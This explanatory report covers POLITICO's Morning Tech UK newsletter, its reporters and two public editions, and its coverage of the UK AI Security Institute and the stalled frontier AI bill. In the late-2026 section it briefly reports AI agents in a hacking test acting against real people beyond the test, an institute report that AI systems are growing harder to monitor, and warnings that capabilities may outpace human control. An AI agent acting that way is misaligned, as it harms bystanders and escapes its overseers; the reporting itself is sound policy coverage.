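# POLITICO's Morning Tech UK newsletter and its coverage of British AI policy

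## What is Morning Tech UK, who writes it and what does an edition contain?

Morning Tech UK, also called Morning Technology UK, is a weekday email briefing on British technology policy. POLITICO's reporters in London write it for subscribers to POLITICO Pro, a paid policy news service sold mainly to organisations. The newsletter launched in February 2023 and covers artificial intelligence, online safety, competition law, copyright, semiconductors and the job moves of people who work on these issues. POLITICO's Washington newsroom produces a separate newsletter called Morning Tech.

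Most editions are behind the paywall. Two, those of 10 November 2023 and 6 February 2024, are public in full on the website of OpenUK, a British industry body for open-source software and other open technology. The London reporters also write for POLITICO's free site.

POLITICO describes itself in the notes to its European app as a nonpartisan news organisation and a subsidiary of Axel Springer SE, the German media group. It launched in Europe in April 2015, with its main operation in Brussels and further offices in London, Berlin and Paris. The Pro service is older, dating from 2011 according to Politico's event page *AI and Tech State of Play* (2026). Subscribers get newsletters and alerts for a policy area, along with analysis, data and tracking tools. The November 2023 edition, for instance, links to a Pro calendar of British technology events and a Pro page on a single bill.

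For most of the newsletter's life, the British ministry responsible for AI was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created it in February 2023, the month the newsletter began. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished it in his first week. The government's page for the ministry, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, lists three successors: a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the culture department (which gained "Digital" in its name) and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. AI policy went to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*. At the same time, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, became the first person in that role to attend cabinet, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes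 the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Ball (2026) noted at the time, in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, that experts disagreed about the break-up. A note by DG Trésor, the French Treasury, records some of the reaction. Matt Clifford, who had advised both Sunak and Keir Starmer on AI, called the reform a big mistake, and critics complained that the industry had lost its single ministerial point of contact. Tom Adeyoola, who chairs the national innovation agency Innovate UK, was very much in favour. Reporters on this beat may now have to pursue a story through three ministries that they could once pursue in one.

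Two other names come up constantly in the newsletter's AI coverage. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests advanced AI models. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. The frontier AI bill is a law Labour promised in 2024 that would bind the few companies building the most powerful models. Ministers had still not brought it forward in autumn 2026, when Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). In October 2026 the government proposed powers over AI companies through a new clause in a cyber security bill, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

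### The launch and the writers

The trade press article *Politico launches new Pro subscription product on UK tech policy* (Tobitt, 2023) reported on 13 February 2023 that a new London team would produce a morning newsletter, then untitled, along with news alerts and articles from 27 February. The service followed similar POLITICO services in Washington and Brussels. Oscar Williams would oversee the team as UK tech and trade editor, with Vincent Manancourt as senior technology reporter and Tom Bristow as technology reporter. Mark Scott, already POLITICO's chief technology correspondent, and Annabelle Dickson, already a political correspondent there, would support them.

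In Tobitt's report for Press Gazette, Williams said the team would be following government tech policy "more closely than anyone else". He also promised to track the plans of Labour, which was then in opposition and would take office seventeen months later.

Williams came from the New Statesman, a political weekly, where he had worked since 2017 and had edited its technology title, NS Tech. Before that he covered technology for the Huffington Post and held editing and production jobs at the Guardian and the Times, according to Ahmed (2023) in *Williams joins Politico as UK tech and trade editor*. Manancourt had covered data protection for POLITICO in Brussels for three years. Roush (2023) adds in *Manancourt to lead UK tech coverage for Politico* that he had been deputy editor of Global Data Review, a specialist publication on data regulation, and has a mathematics degree. Bristow had been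 investigations editor at Archant, a regional newspaper publisher, and then a curator and fact-checker for Meta, a company he would now cover.

Laurie Clarke joined as a tech reporter in May 2023, according to *Laurie Clarke*, a staff profile on The Org. Clarke had freelanced for more than a year, and before that had reported for the New Statesman's technology title while Williams was at the magazine. By November 2023 the editions listed Manancourt, Bristow and Clarke as contacts for tips. Joseph Bambridge is named with Williams in the credits at the foot of both public editions. The credits do not give his role, but their position away from the bylines suggests editing.

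Two members of the founding team then left. Scott moved to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, on 2 September 2024 (DFRLab, *Atlantic Council names Mark Scott as senior resident fellow*, 2024). By December, Manancourt had left for a policy and communications firm (Roush, *Tech reporter Manancourt joins policy and comms firm*, 2024).

Politico Europe's *Tech Reporter* (2025), a job advertisement published four months later, on 10 April 2025, is the fullest public description of the work. The reporter would co-write the daily newsletter for Pro subscribers, find scoops for both the paid service and the free site, and cover how policy affected industry as well as the political fallout. They would also explain "what really drives" British tech policy and "who the power players are". POLITICO wanted a "politics obsessive" who could develop sources and work quickly. Although it expected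 its Pro readers to be a "sophisticated audience of insiders", it called knowledge of tech policy "desirable, though not essential". So it was looking first for a Westminster reporter, and was willing to let that person learn the technology on the job.

POLITICO probably filled that position with Mizy Clifton, a former fellow at the news site Semafor. Roush (2025) reported in *Politico hires Clifton as tech reporter in Europe* that Clifton would start in London on 12 May 2025. Roush does not connect the appointment to the advertisement, but the city, job title and timing all fit.

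It is uncertain who writes the newsletter in late 2026. The last edition with known authors is from 6 February 2024. The latest dated evidence of the team is a free-site article from 12 November 2025, *Planning, power and politics threaten Britain's AI dreams* (Bristow, Earl and Bambridge, 2025), when Bristow and Bambridge were still at POLITICO. The two were probably still working on the newsletter too, since the company's advertisement had described the newsletter and free site as one job, but a byline on the free site doesn't prove it.

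The newsletter's name is also uncertain. Both public editions sign off as "Morning Technology", without "UK", and neither the launch report nor the 2025 advertisement names the newsletter. "Morning Tech UK" may therefore be a later name or an informal one.

### The edition of 6 February 2024

Manancourt has the main byline on *Rishi bides his time on AI*, and Bristow and Clarke are credited below it as "with". POLITICO's site rates the edition as a ten-minute read and offers a synthetic-voice version lasting a little over eleven and a half minutes. The edition opens with a three-line "sneak peek": the government's response on its AI white paper had arrived, ministers were cooling on a review of social media harms, and the AI Safety Institute had lost two prominent hires. A first-person greeting follows, in which Manancourt mentions that he is about to play football for the first time since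 becoming a father, and then a request for "news, tips and views" with three email addresses.

The main item, headed "Driving the day", describes the government's forthcoming response to the consultation on its March 2023 AI white paper. A white paper sets out a British government's policy before it legislates, and this one had promised a light-touch, "pro-innovation" approach. DSIT had told the reporters that the full response would be published later that day, once ministers had laid it before the House of Commons, so subscribers could not yet read it themselves.

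The reporters listed several measures. Regulators would have until 30 April to publish their approach to AI, and their answers would help identify gaps in the existing rules. A £10 million fund would help them prepare. A new steering committee would coordinate them, because the existing forum included only the data, competition, media and financial regulators, and many more bodies now had to deal with AI. Nearly £90 million of public research money would go to nine research hubs and a partnership with the United States on responsible AI.

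Manancourt and colleagues found very little on binding law. The government had moved closer to considering "targeted binding measures" for the most advanced general-purpose AI, but with so many caveats that the reporters thought Britain was about where it had been ten months earlier. Ministers had produced a list of questions to settle before they would consider new rules, but the reporters pointed out that they had set no tests or thresholds that would trigger legislation. They also noticed that the government was avoiding the word "consultation" while saying that it needed to consult experts. As many as 90 regulators would have to bid for the £10 million, and the reporters calculated that an even split would give each about £111,000, which they called "pocket money".

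The comparison with other governments is less exact. The reporters wrote that Britain's caution came days after the European Union had reached a deal on its AI law, and while the Biden administration was pressing on with an executive order. In fact, EU negotiators had struck their political deal in December 2023, and member states' ambassadors had approved the final text the week before the reporters wrote. An insider would have known which event they meant, but a newcomer could easily have got the date of the deal wrong.

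They quoted one outside critic, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of data and AI. Birtwistle said that passing an AI law takes a year or more, about as long as ChatGPT took to go from a niche research area to mass use. He argued that a government that waits until it sees the harm may be "powerless" to prevent it.

In their own reply, labelled "But but but", the reporters suggested that waiting might not be the worst course for a technology moving this fast. The EU now had to implement a law with no precedent, and its record of enforcing existing laws, such as its data protection regulation, was open to doubt. Britain could watch how that went before writing its own rules.

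These two arguments only partly address each other. Birtwistle was worried about how long Parliament takes once it has decided to act, and watching Brussels does not shorten that. Nor does Birtwistle's point about speed address the reporters' concern about locking in a bad law. A third position appears a few lines later, in a note that the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, would face a House of Lords committee that afternoon whose members thought the government was too preoccupied with AI safety and was neglecting innovation. No minister defends the policy in the item, and no AI company comments on it. The only other reaction is from Greg Clark, a Conservative MP who chaired the Commons science committee and had earlier criticised the government for acting too slowly. Clark welcomed the analysis of regulatory gaps.

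All this takes eleven short paragraphs, most of which open with a label of two or three words ("Not happy", "Delay, delay"). A reader in a hurry can get the gist from the labels alone. According to a separate line below, AISI had published a progress report the day before and had started testing advanced systems before their release.

The "Agenda" section is a diary of items that a lobbyist or an official could act on the same morning. It gives the time of Donelan's hearing, the stage a bill on automated vehicles had reached in the Lords, and an event in Parliament for Safer Internet Day. Officials from DSIT and the Home Office would be at an open-technology conference in "listening mode". In keeping with Williams's promise to watch Labour, the section also reports that Peter Kyle, then the party's shadow technology secretary, was touring Washington and had met officials from the National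 Security Council and the Department of Commerce.

"Around the world" has four items, none of them the team's own reporting. Two link to Reuters stories, one on Huawei's shortage of AI chips and one on job cuts at Snap. The others cover a partnership between Semafor, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a ruling by Meta's Oversight Board on a doctored video of Joe Biden.

The section on online safety has more original reporting. The mother of Brianna Ghey, a murdered teenager, had called at the weekend for limits on phones and social media for under-16s, which revived talk of a government review. The reporters, citing no named source, wrote that they had heard "whispers" that the review was not going ahead. They also reported facts a reader could check: Sunak had declined to say whether the government would consider the idea, and both he and the education secretary had stressed the existing Online Safety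 Act when asked. DSIT had always called reports of a review "speculative". A second item covers Labour's demand that technology executives be legally liable if their marketplaces fail to stop illegal knife sales.

"Movers & shakers" covers jobs and opens with the AISI news from the preview. The institute had appointed two research directors, Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, as the newsletter had reported the day before. It had also confirmed that two of its most senior researchers were leaving after less than six months. David Krueger was returning to academic work and AI safety advocacy. Rumman Chowdhury, named as a research director only in October, was leaving "in part" to concentrate on other projects. The item links to the institute's progress report but includes no comment from Krueger or Chowdhury, so readers can't tell whether there were reasons beyond the official ones. The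 section then lists vacancies at DSIT, the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, the cybersecurity company Darktrace and Vodafone. According to the newsletter, Vodafone wanted a government affairs manager because its planned merger with Three was under scrutiny.

The edition ends with "Before you go", a series of short items that mostly relay other people's announcements. In the most substantial, DSIT and the state research funder invite bids to host AI computing systems, with 2,000 specialised chips or the equivalent by 2026, as part of a £500 million expansion. Others cover research grants at Cambridge, money for chip firms, a report on community technology, and a data deal between Amazon and the newspaper group Reach.

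### How the edition of 10 November 2023 compares

Two editions out of several hundred are not a representative sample, and they were probably not chosen at random. Both mention OpenUK, which has them on its website. OpenUK signed the statement that led the November 2023 edition and hosted the conference listed in the February 2024 edition's diary. Both editions also date from the last year of Conservative government, before Labour's promised bill and before AISI changed its name.

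*Shots fired in the AI data wars* (Clarke and Bristow, 2023), the November edition, has much the same structure as the February one. It has a three-line preview, a personal greeting (Clarke was off on holiday), a main item, a diary, world news and closing briefs, in that order, and the site lists it as a nine-minute read. The sections between the world news and the briefs differ. In November they covered guidance under the Online Safety Act and a competition bill nearing its next stage in the Commons, and there was no section on job moves. The diary was much shorter, with two dates and a link to the Pro calendar, perhaps because it was a Friday. The November edition also had a sponsor, Instagram, while the February one had none.

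The position of AI policy within an edition varied. The November edition led with AI and copyright, and put Donelan's statement to Parliament on the Bletchley Park summit, the international AI safety meeting Britain had just hosted, near the bottom under the label "Hyperbole alert". She had told MPs of a turning point in history, but Clarke and Bristow thought the results were significant without being that important. The white paper item three months later has a similar tone. Both editions also label opposing arguments with "But but but", and the November one uses "The other side" twice.

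The November copy also carries a correction at the foot of the page. POLITICO removed the original version's suggestion that a line about not breaking encryption was missing from the documents that Ofcom, the communications regulator, had published on its website.

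## How did POLITICO's London team cover the AI Security Institute, and did its reporting hold up?

The AI Security Institute examines advanced AI models to find out what they can do and how people might misuse them. Sunak's government created it from the earlier Frontier AI Taskforce in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. In April 2026 the institute tested a preview of Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

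A test like this is most useful before release, while the developer can still add safeguards or delay the launch. At that stage only the developer has the model, and no British law obliges it to give the institute access, though refusing may annoy ministers. The leading companies have allowed pre-release tests voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026).

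At Bletchley, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to test new models before release. The government's press release was vaguer, describing a statement in which both sides recognised their "crucial role" in testing models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society.

When Labour ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, responded to doubts about the change by saying that security had been its focus from the start. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the change. Hogarth was partly right, because the tests for weapons and hacking were there from the beginning. But the Bletchley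 statement had also covered harms to society, and ministers were now excluding some of those. The renaming did not change the terms on which companies granted access. Both public editions of Morning Tech UK predate the renaming, so outsiders can't see how the newsletter covered it.

### The April 2024 story

The team's most disputed story about the institute appeared on POLITICO's free site in April 2024, when the institute was about five months old. It reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and that neither had given the institute access for pre-release testing, "according to four people close to the matter". It also reported that Anthropic, which had released models in March, had "yet to allow" such testing.

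In February, the edition that reported the loss of two senior researchers had also carried more hopeful news. In it, Manancourt and colleagues relayed the institute's announcement that it had begun testing advanced systems before release. That report and the later story could both be true if only some companies were cooperating. Judging by the argument that followed, the later story presented Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the only company doing so.

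Two executives spoke on the record. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He added that Meta's "principal relationship" was with the American AI Safety Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company was working with the British institute on how government testing before release might work. He called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

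These remarks support some parts of the story more than others. Clark described something that still had to be worked out, which fits the claim about Anthropic. Clegg gave a reason why Meta might refuse access, but did not say that it had. Neither remark is relevant to the claim about OpenAI, which depended on the story's four unnamed sources.

### The objections

The story caused an argument on two online forums that many AI safety researchers read. Some people there had seen posts accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of breaking their word, and one commenter asked what exactly the companies had promised. The commenter found a document that seemed to be the agreement, but it contained no commitment by the named companies to submit future models to the institute. The commenter also complained that POLITICO and other outlets had written about the agreement without linking to it.

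Others thought the companies had promised something, even if nobody had published the wording. One recalled hearing from many people in AI policy, including some at the institute, that the companies had made such commitments, and argued that a laboratory ought to correct officials if it knows they believe it has made a promise. A participant in the second discussion reviewed Sunak's speech and the press release and concluded that the companies had probably agreed verbally. On that reading, they had broken the spirit of the agreement but not a specific written commitment. The companies' public comments at the time hadn't disputed Sunak's account.

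This objection is a good one against anyone who said the companies had broken a formal commitment. It is much weaker against the story's central claim, because whether OpenAI had given the institute access doesn't depend on whether it had promised to. POLITICO could still have helped its readers by showing them the text or telling them that the government had never published one.

A second objection came from a commenter who said that people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic had privately told them the story was "very wrong". These people said that Google DeepMind was not the only laboratory sharing models before release, but that they could say little more because information about unreleased models was secret.

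Outsiders cannot check the commenter's claim, because the commenter did not name the people, say how many there were or specify which of the two companies was involved. Staff at the institute would have known the truth, but they had a reason to dislike a story that made their employer look ineffective. POLITICO's four sources were also anonymous, but the reporters knew who they were and could compare their accounts.

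The denial may also dispute only part of the story, since the commenter did not name the company. If Anthropic had begun sharing an unreleased model, Google DeepMind was not the only company doing so, but the story could still have been right about OpenAI and Meta. If OpenAI was denying the claim about its own model, the denial directly contradicted the story's main claim.

The story was probably right about Meta and about Anthropic's March models, but its claim about OpenAI is unproven. Its description was soon out of date, because by the end of 2024 the institute had published results from pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Those results show that access was possible and that the practical difficulties Clark mentioned could be overcome, but they don't show that either company had cooperated in April.

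### Whether access could be relied on

The story also made the wider point that the institute's access was less secure than Sunak had suggested. Later evidence supports that point more clearly than it supports the details about particular models.

In 2024 companies did put some promises in writing. At a summit in Seoul, Google and others signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and their own risk assessments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, reported the next year that 60 British lawmakers had accused the company of breaking those commitments. Their open letter, which the campaign group PauseAI published, said that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without key safety information. (Nolan dates the summit to February 2024, but it took place in May.)

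The lawmakers' complaint was about what Google had published. It does not establish whether the institute saw Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, so it cannot confirm the 2024 story's claims about testing. But it does show how weak enforcement is even when a company has signed a document, since the lawmakers' recourse was to write an open letter. Google had also apparently looked like the most cooperative company in April 2024.

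In January 2026 a minister refused to say which models the institute tests. There are commercial reasons for keeping unreleased products secret, and the private denials of 2024 had cited the same secrecy. Readers therefore have no complete official list against which to check POLITICO's story or the objections to it.

In the clearest case, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the institute. Lucy Fisher and Madhumita Murgia broke the story in the Financial Times and, according to The Next Web, described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism among American companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described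 this as a fear that only Washington would review frontier AI.

The Cabinet Office, which had taken over AI policy in July, avoided criticising Anthropic. The department's spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

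Outside reaction was harsher. The Next Web quoted Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, who called any British AI strategy that relied on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". McBride argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and might see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that depends on companies volunteering "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Such a law would address Newton-Rex's complaint but could worsen the problem McBride described, because Britain would be forcing American companies to accept the tests.

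The word "first" seems to conflict with the 2024 story. If OpenAI and Meta released their next models without giving the institute access, Mythos 5.1 was not the first major model that a company had withheld from it. ITPro made the narrower claim that the institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's models. That seems to conflict even more with POLITICO's reporting, which said Anthropic had released its March 2024 models without such a test. Clark's on-the-record comments also suggest this.

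The accounts may differ for a few reasons. OpenAI and Meta may have granted access in the last days before their launches, after POLITICO had published. The Financial Times may have been counting from when pre-release testing became routine, which would leave out the institute's first months. Or POLITICO's sources may have been wrong. The second explanation seems the most likely because it also covers Anthropic's March models, but it is a guess about what the newspaper meant. Whichever is right, the Mythos 5.1 case does not show that access had been complete until September 2026.

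### The White House request

Anthropic had not explained its decision when the Financial Times story appeared. POLITICO published a likely explanation on 24 September 2026, in an article on its open American site by Sophia Cai and the London team's Joseph Bambridge.

According to The Next Web, Cai and Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told POLITICO that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

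POLITICO wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Anthropic declined to comment, but it had said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the government to widen access to domestic and international partners. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access.

This story has much better support than the one from 2024. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies had responded to Reuters, so the Telegraph was the only source for the reversal at that point.

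Other outlets made the story sound more final than it was. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute "won't be granted access" to the companies' new models, and linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had all come out on 22 September. According to both Kelly and The Next Web, POLITICO had reported that the Americans would test models first. That order could still shut the British out in practice if a company launched a model as soon as the American review ended. It would also explain how the institute could test GPT-6 Astra that same month while Washington claimed to have applied its policy to every model.

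Clegg's 2024 remark looks more important in this light. Meta said then that it preferred to deal mainly with the American institute, to avoid repeating the work in every country. In 2026 the pressure came from the American government, for security reasons. The British institute had no power to insist in either case.

### The institute in late 2026

In August the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had acted against real people during one of its hacking tests. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. The institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).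 The government had meanwhile strengthened the institute's leadership by naming Jade Leung vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Pre-release testing also continued. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, draws on such tests and reports that AI systems are losing several properties that allow people to monitor them. If the Telegraph was right that Washington had changed course, Anthropic was by then free to share new models with the institute again, though the White House could repeat its request.

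The institute wrote to Prime Minister Burnham on 29 November, and he read parts of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham credited Sunak with setting up the institute and called it a "global asset".

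The institute is now due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, ahead of Britain's presidency of the group in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office lists another £500 million from the Budget to cover frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but does not give the institute's share.

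Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had asked Narayan in a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The government plans to give the institute legal powers, but in the November announcement Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluating their models.

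## How did it cover DSIT and the repeatedly delayed frontier AI bill?

The frontier AI bill was meant to make the companies that build the most powerful models submit them for government testing before release. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, described this duty as a way to hold nine companies to the voluntary agreements they had made at the time of the Bletchley summit. A law would have ended the argument over what those companies had promised. The bill would also have set out AISI's job and powers in an Act of Parliament. This would have made the institute more secure, because ministers had created it without legislation and could close it or change its job in the same way.

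Labour originally planned to introduce a short AI bill within months of taking office, according to The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* (2025). The bill would have focused on large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, and required companies to hand over their models to the institute. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary in July 2024, also talked of requiring companies to release their safety data. The Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney quoted that remark in her PoliticsHome opinion article *The stakes are too high* (2025).

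### From the manifesto to the 2026 King's Speech

Labour's June 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and, in the same sentence, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The pledge to regulate was much firmer than the Conservative white paper response, which Manancourt and colleagues had criticised in detail in the newsletter that February.

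The commitment to a frontier AI bill weakened almost at once. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", which Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called somewhat more tentative. Nover wrote in *From Sunak to Starmer* that Starmer had been set to announce a bill in the speech, but that the government pulled it at the last minute for undisclosed reasons.

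Kyle said on 26 July that the government remained committed to AI legislation, and promised a consultation "shortly". In November he said he would bring in the law within the next year. Olney complained in September 2025 that DSIT had still not held the consultation, and had answered her request for a date with a general statement about regulators.

In February 2025, the Guardian broke the news of the first long delay in an article headlined *UK delays plans to regulate AI*. A senior Labour source told the newspaper that the bill was "properly in the background" and that there were "no hard proposals" for its contents. Another Labour source said that a version had been ready for months but that its future was now uncertain because of Donald Trump. Both accounts could be true if ministers had a draft but no longer supported it. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, said there was "no bill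 at the moment". By the summer, however, he was repeating Kyle's July 2024 statement word for word, if Olney quoted them both correctly.

In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety. He had told the Commons in May that such a bill was the right place to deal with AI and copyright, so the news was mainly the delay of at least a year. The bill would not be ready for the next King's Speech, which several sources correctly expected in May 2026.

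Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), a column in the magazine of the Chartered Institute of Public Relations, credits POLITICO's Tom Bristow with first reporting that a bill looked very unlikely. *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* (Hersey, 2025) reports that Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle in September, then told MPs on 3 December that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the next session of Parliament. She preferred laws aimed at particular problems, such as protecting children online.

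The column does not say whether Bristow's report appeared in Morning Tech UK, elsewhere on POLITICO Pro or on the free site. Its headline calls the bill "scrapped", but Kendall was talking about only one session.

According to Influence, Bristow had reported that ministers instead hoped to deal with harms from AI through the Online Safety Act and were amending a crime and policing bill to address child sexual abuse material, while AISI would carry on with its work. That account proved largely accurate. The crime bill became law on 29 April 2026. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke, the new law gives ministers power to amend the Online Safety Act to cover illegal AI-generated content and the use of chatbots to commit certain serious offences. It also makes it a crime to make or possess AI tools adapted to produce images of child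 sexual abuse, and to make or supply tools that create fake intimate images.

By the spring of 2026, Labour had acted on its manifesto pledge about deepfakes but not on the one about the most powerful models. The King's Speech of 13 May listed 37 bills, none of them an AI bill. The closest was a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

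### POLITICO's article of April 2026

A few weeks before that speech, POLITICO apparently published "How the UK fell out of love with an AI bill", a long account of how Labour lost interest. Daily AI Bites' *The UK Just Gave Up on AI Regulation* (2026) describes the article, but too unreliably to replace it as a source.

According to Daily AI Bites, POLITICO's story begins with a September 2024 speech at Imperial College London, where Kyle, Britain's "trade chief", said that a technology pact with the United States would not constrain British AI law. The two governments did not sign that pact until September 2025. The website also attributes the bill's collapse to a combination of reasons but gives only one, that supporters of Brexit had turned the EU's AI Act into a warning against regulation. An article on the site dated April 2026 says that the summer of 2026 "came and went".

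The website lists POLITICO's article among its sources, which is some evidence that the article exists and appeared that month. The explanation about Brexit may be POLITICO's, or the website may have garbled or invented it, so it would be unwise to quote it as the London team's view. If the date is right, the team reported the bill's loss of support before the King's Speech showed it.

The Guardian therefore broke the two big stories about delay in 2025, and POLITICO's known contribution came later, as the government moved from postponing the bill to abandoning it. This comparison may be unfair to the newsletter because it is paywalled, and it could have reported the delays to subscribers before the Guardian did without non-subscribers knowing.

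### Why the bill kept slipping

The most common explanation for the delay is that ministers did not want to annoy Washington. The Guardian cited sources saying so in February 2025, and reported again in June that ministers had waited in order to align with the Trump administration. This is consistent with events at a summit in Paris in February, where JD Vance, the American vice-president, attacked "excessive regulation" of AI in Europe, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration. Chi Onwurah's science committee asked Vallance whether the missing bill was a response to criticism of Europe by Vance and Elon Musk.

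The claim about Trump has less independent support than the number of articles suggests. Jackson relied on the Guardian's anonymous sources, and so did the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) in its note on the delay. The claim also doesn't explain the earliest setback. The government dropped the bill from the King's Speech in July 2024, when Joe Biden was still president and had his own executive order on AI safety.

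Later trade talks only partly support it. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, describes a deal meant to align the two countries' AI policies, which would have given ministers a reason to avoid a law Washington disliked. But she says the talks have stalled over Britain's digital services tax and its online safety rules. Ministers kept both despite American pressure.

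The copyright dispute better explains the delay in the summer of 2025. The government was then fighting the House of Lords over a data bill, because it wanted to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Elton John and Paul McCartney were among the artists campaigning against the plan. A government source told the Guardian that the AI bill was a "vehicle" for finding a solution to the dispute. Kyle had said much the same in the Commons, so this explanation doesn't depend on anonymous sources alone.

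Adding copyright to the bill meant that the rules on testing had to wait for a settlement between the technology companies and the creative industries, who hadn't reached one. By May 2026 the government said that it "no longer has a preferred option" on copyright and would not change the law until it was confident in a solution. Kendall could have separated the two subjects again and gone back to the short bill, so copyright can't explain why she didn't.

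The remaining explanation is that the government prioritised economic growth. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes how the Starmer government saw AI as key to growth from its first months, when Kyle asked Matt Clifford to write an action plan for AI. The plan came out in January 2025, the month before the Guardian reported the delay. In March DSIT said it was refining its proposals so that they would "incentivise innovation and investment".

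None of this proves that the focus on growth stopped the bill, and Kyle had argued that safety legislation would help the country benefit from AI. But the growth explanation overlaps with the others. According to the Guardian's sources, ministers' concern about Trump was that regulation might make Britain less attractive to AI companies, which is as much an economic worry as a diplomatic one. A government that cared more about the bill could probably have passed the short version in its first months, before either Trump or copyright became an obstacle.

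The bill was delayed despite public support for government powers over AI. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, 88% of people thought the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk.

### Narayan at the Politico Pub

By September 2026 some MPs wanted much more than the original bill. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, and that the government had replied that a ban was not the right approach. Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that would surpass people and might escape their control.

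Later that month Narayan, the AI minister, spoke at the Politico Pub, POLITICO's venue at Labour's annual conference. He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. Breese reported the remarks for Tech Policy Press and linked to the broadcast.

Narayan saw no need for a bill for its own sake, partly for practical reasons. He said that Britain did not have the energy or data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model of the usual kind there.

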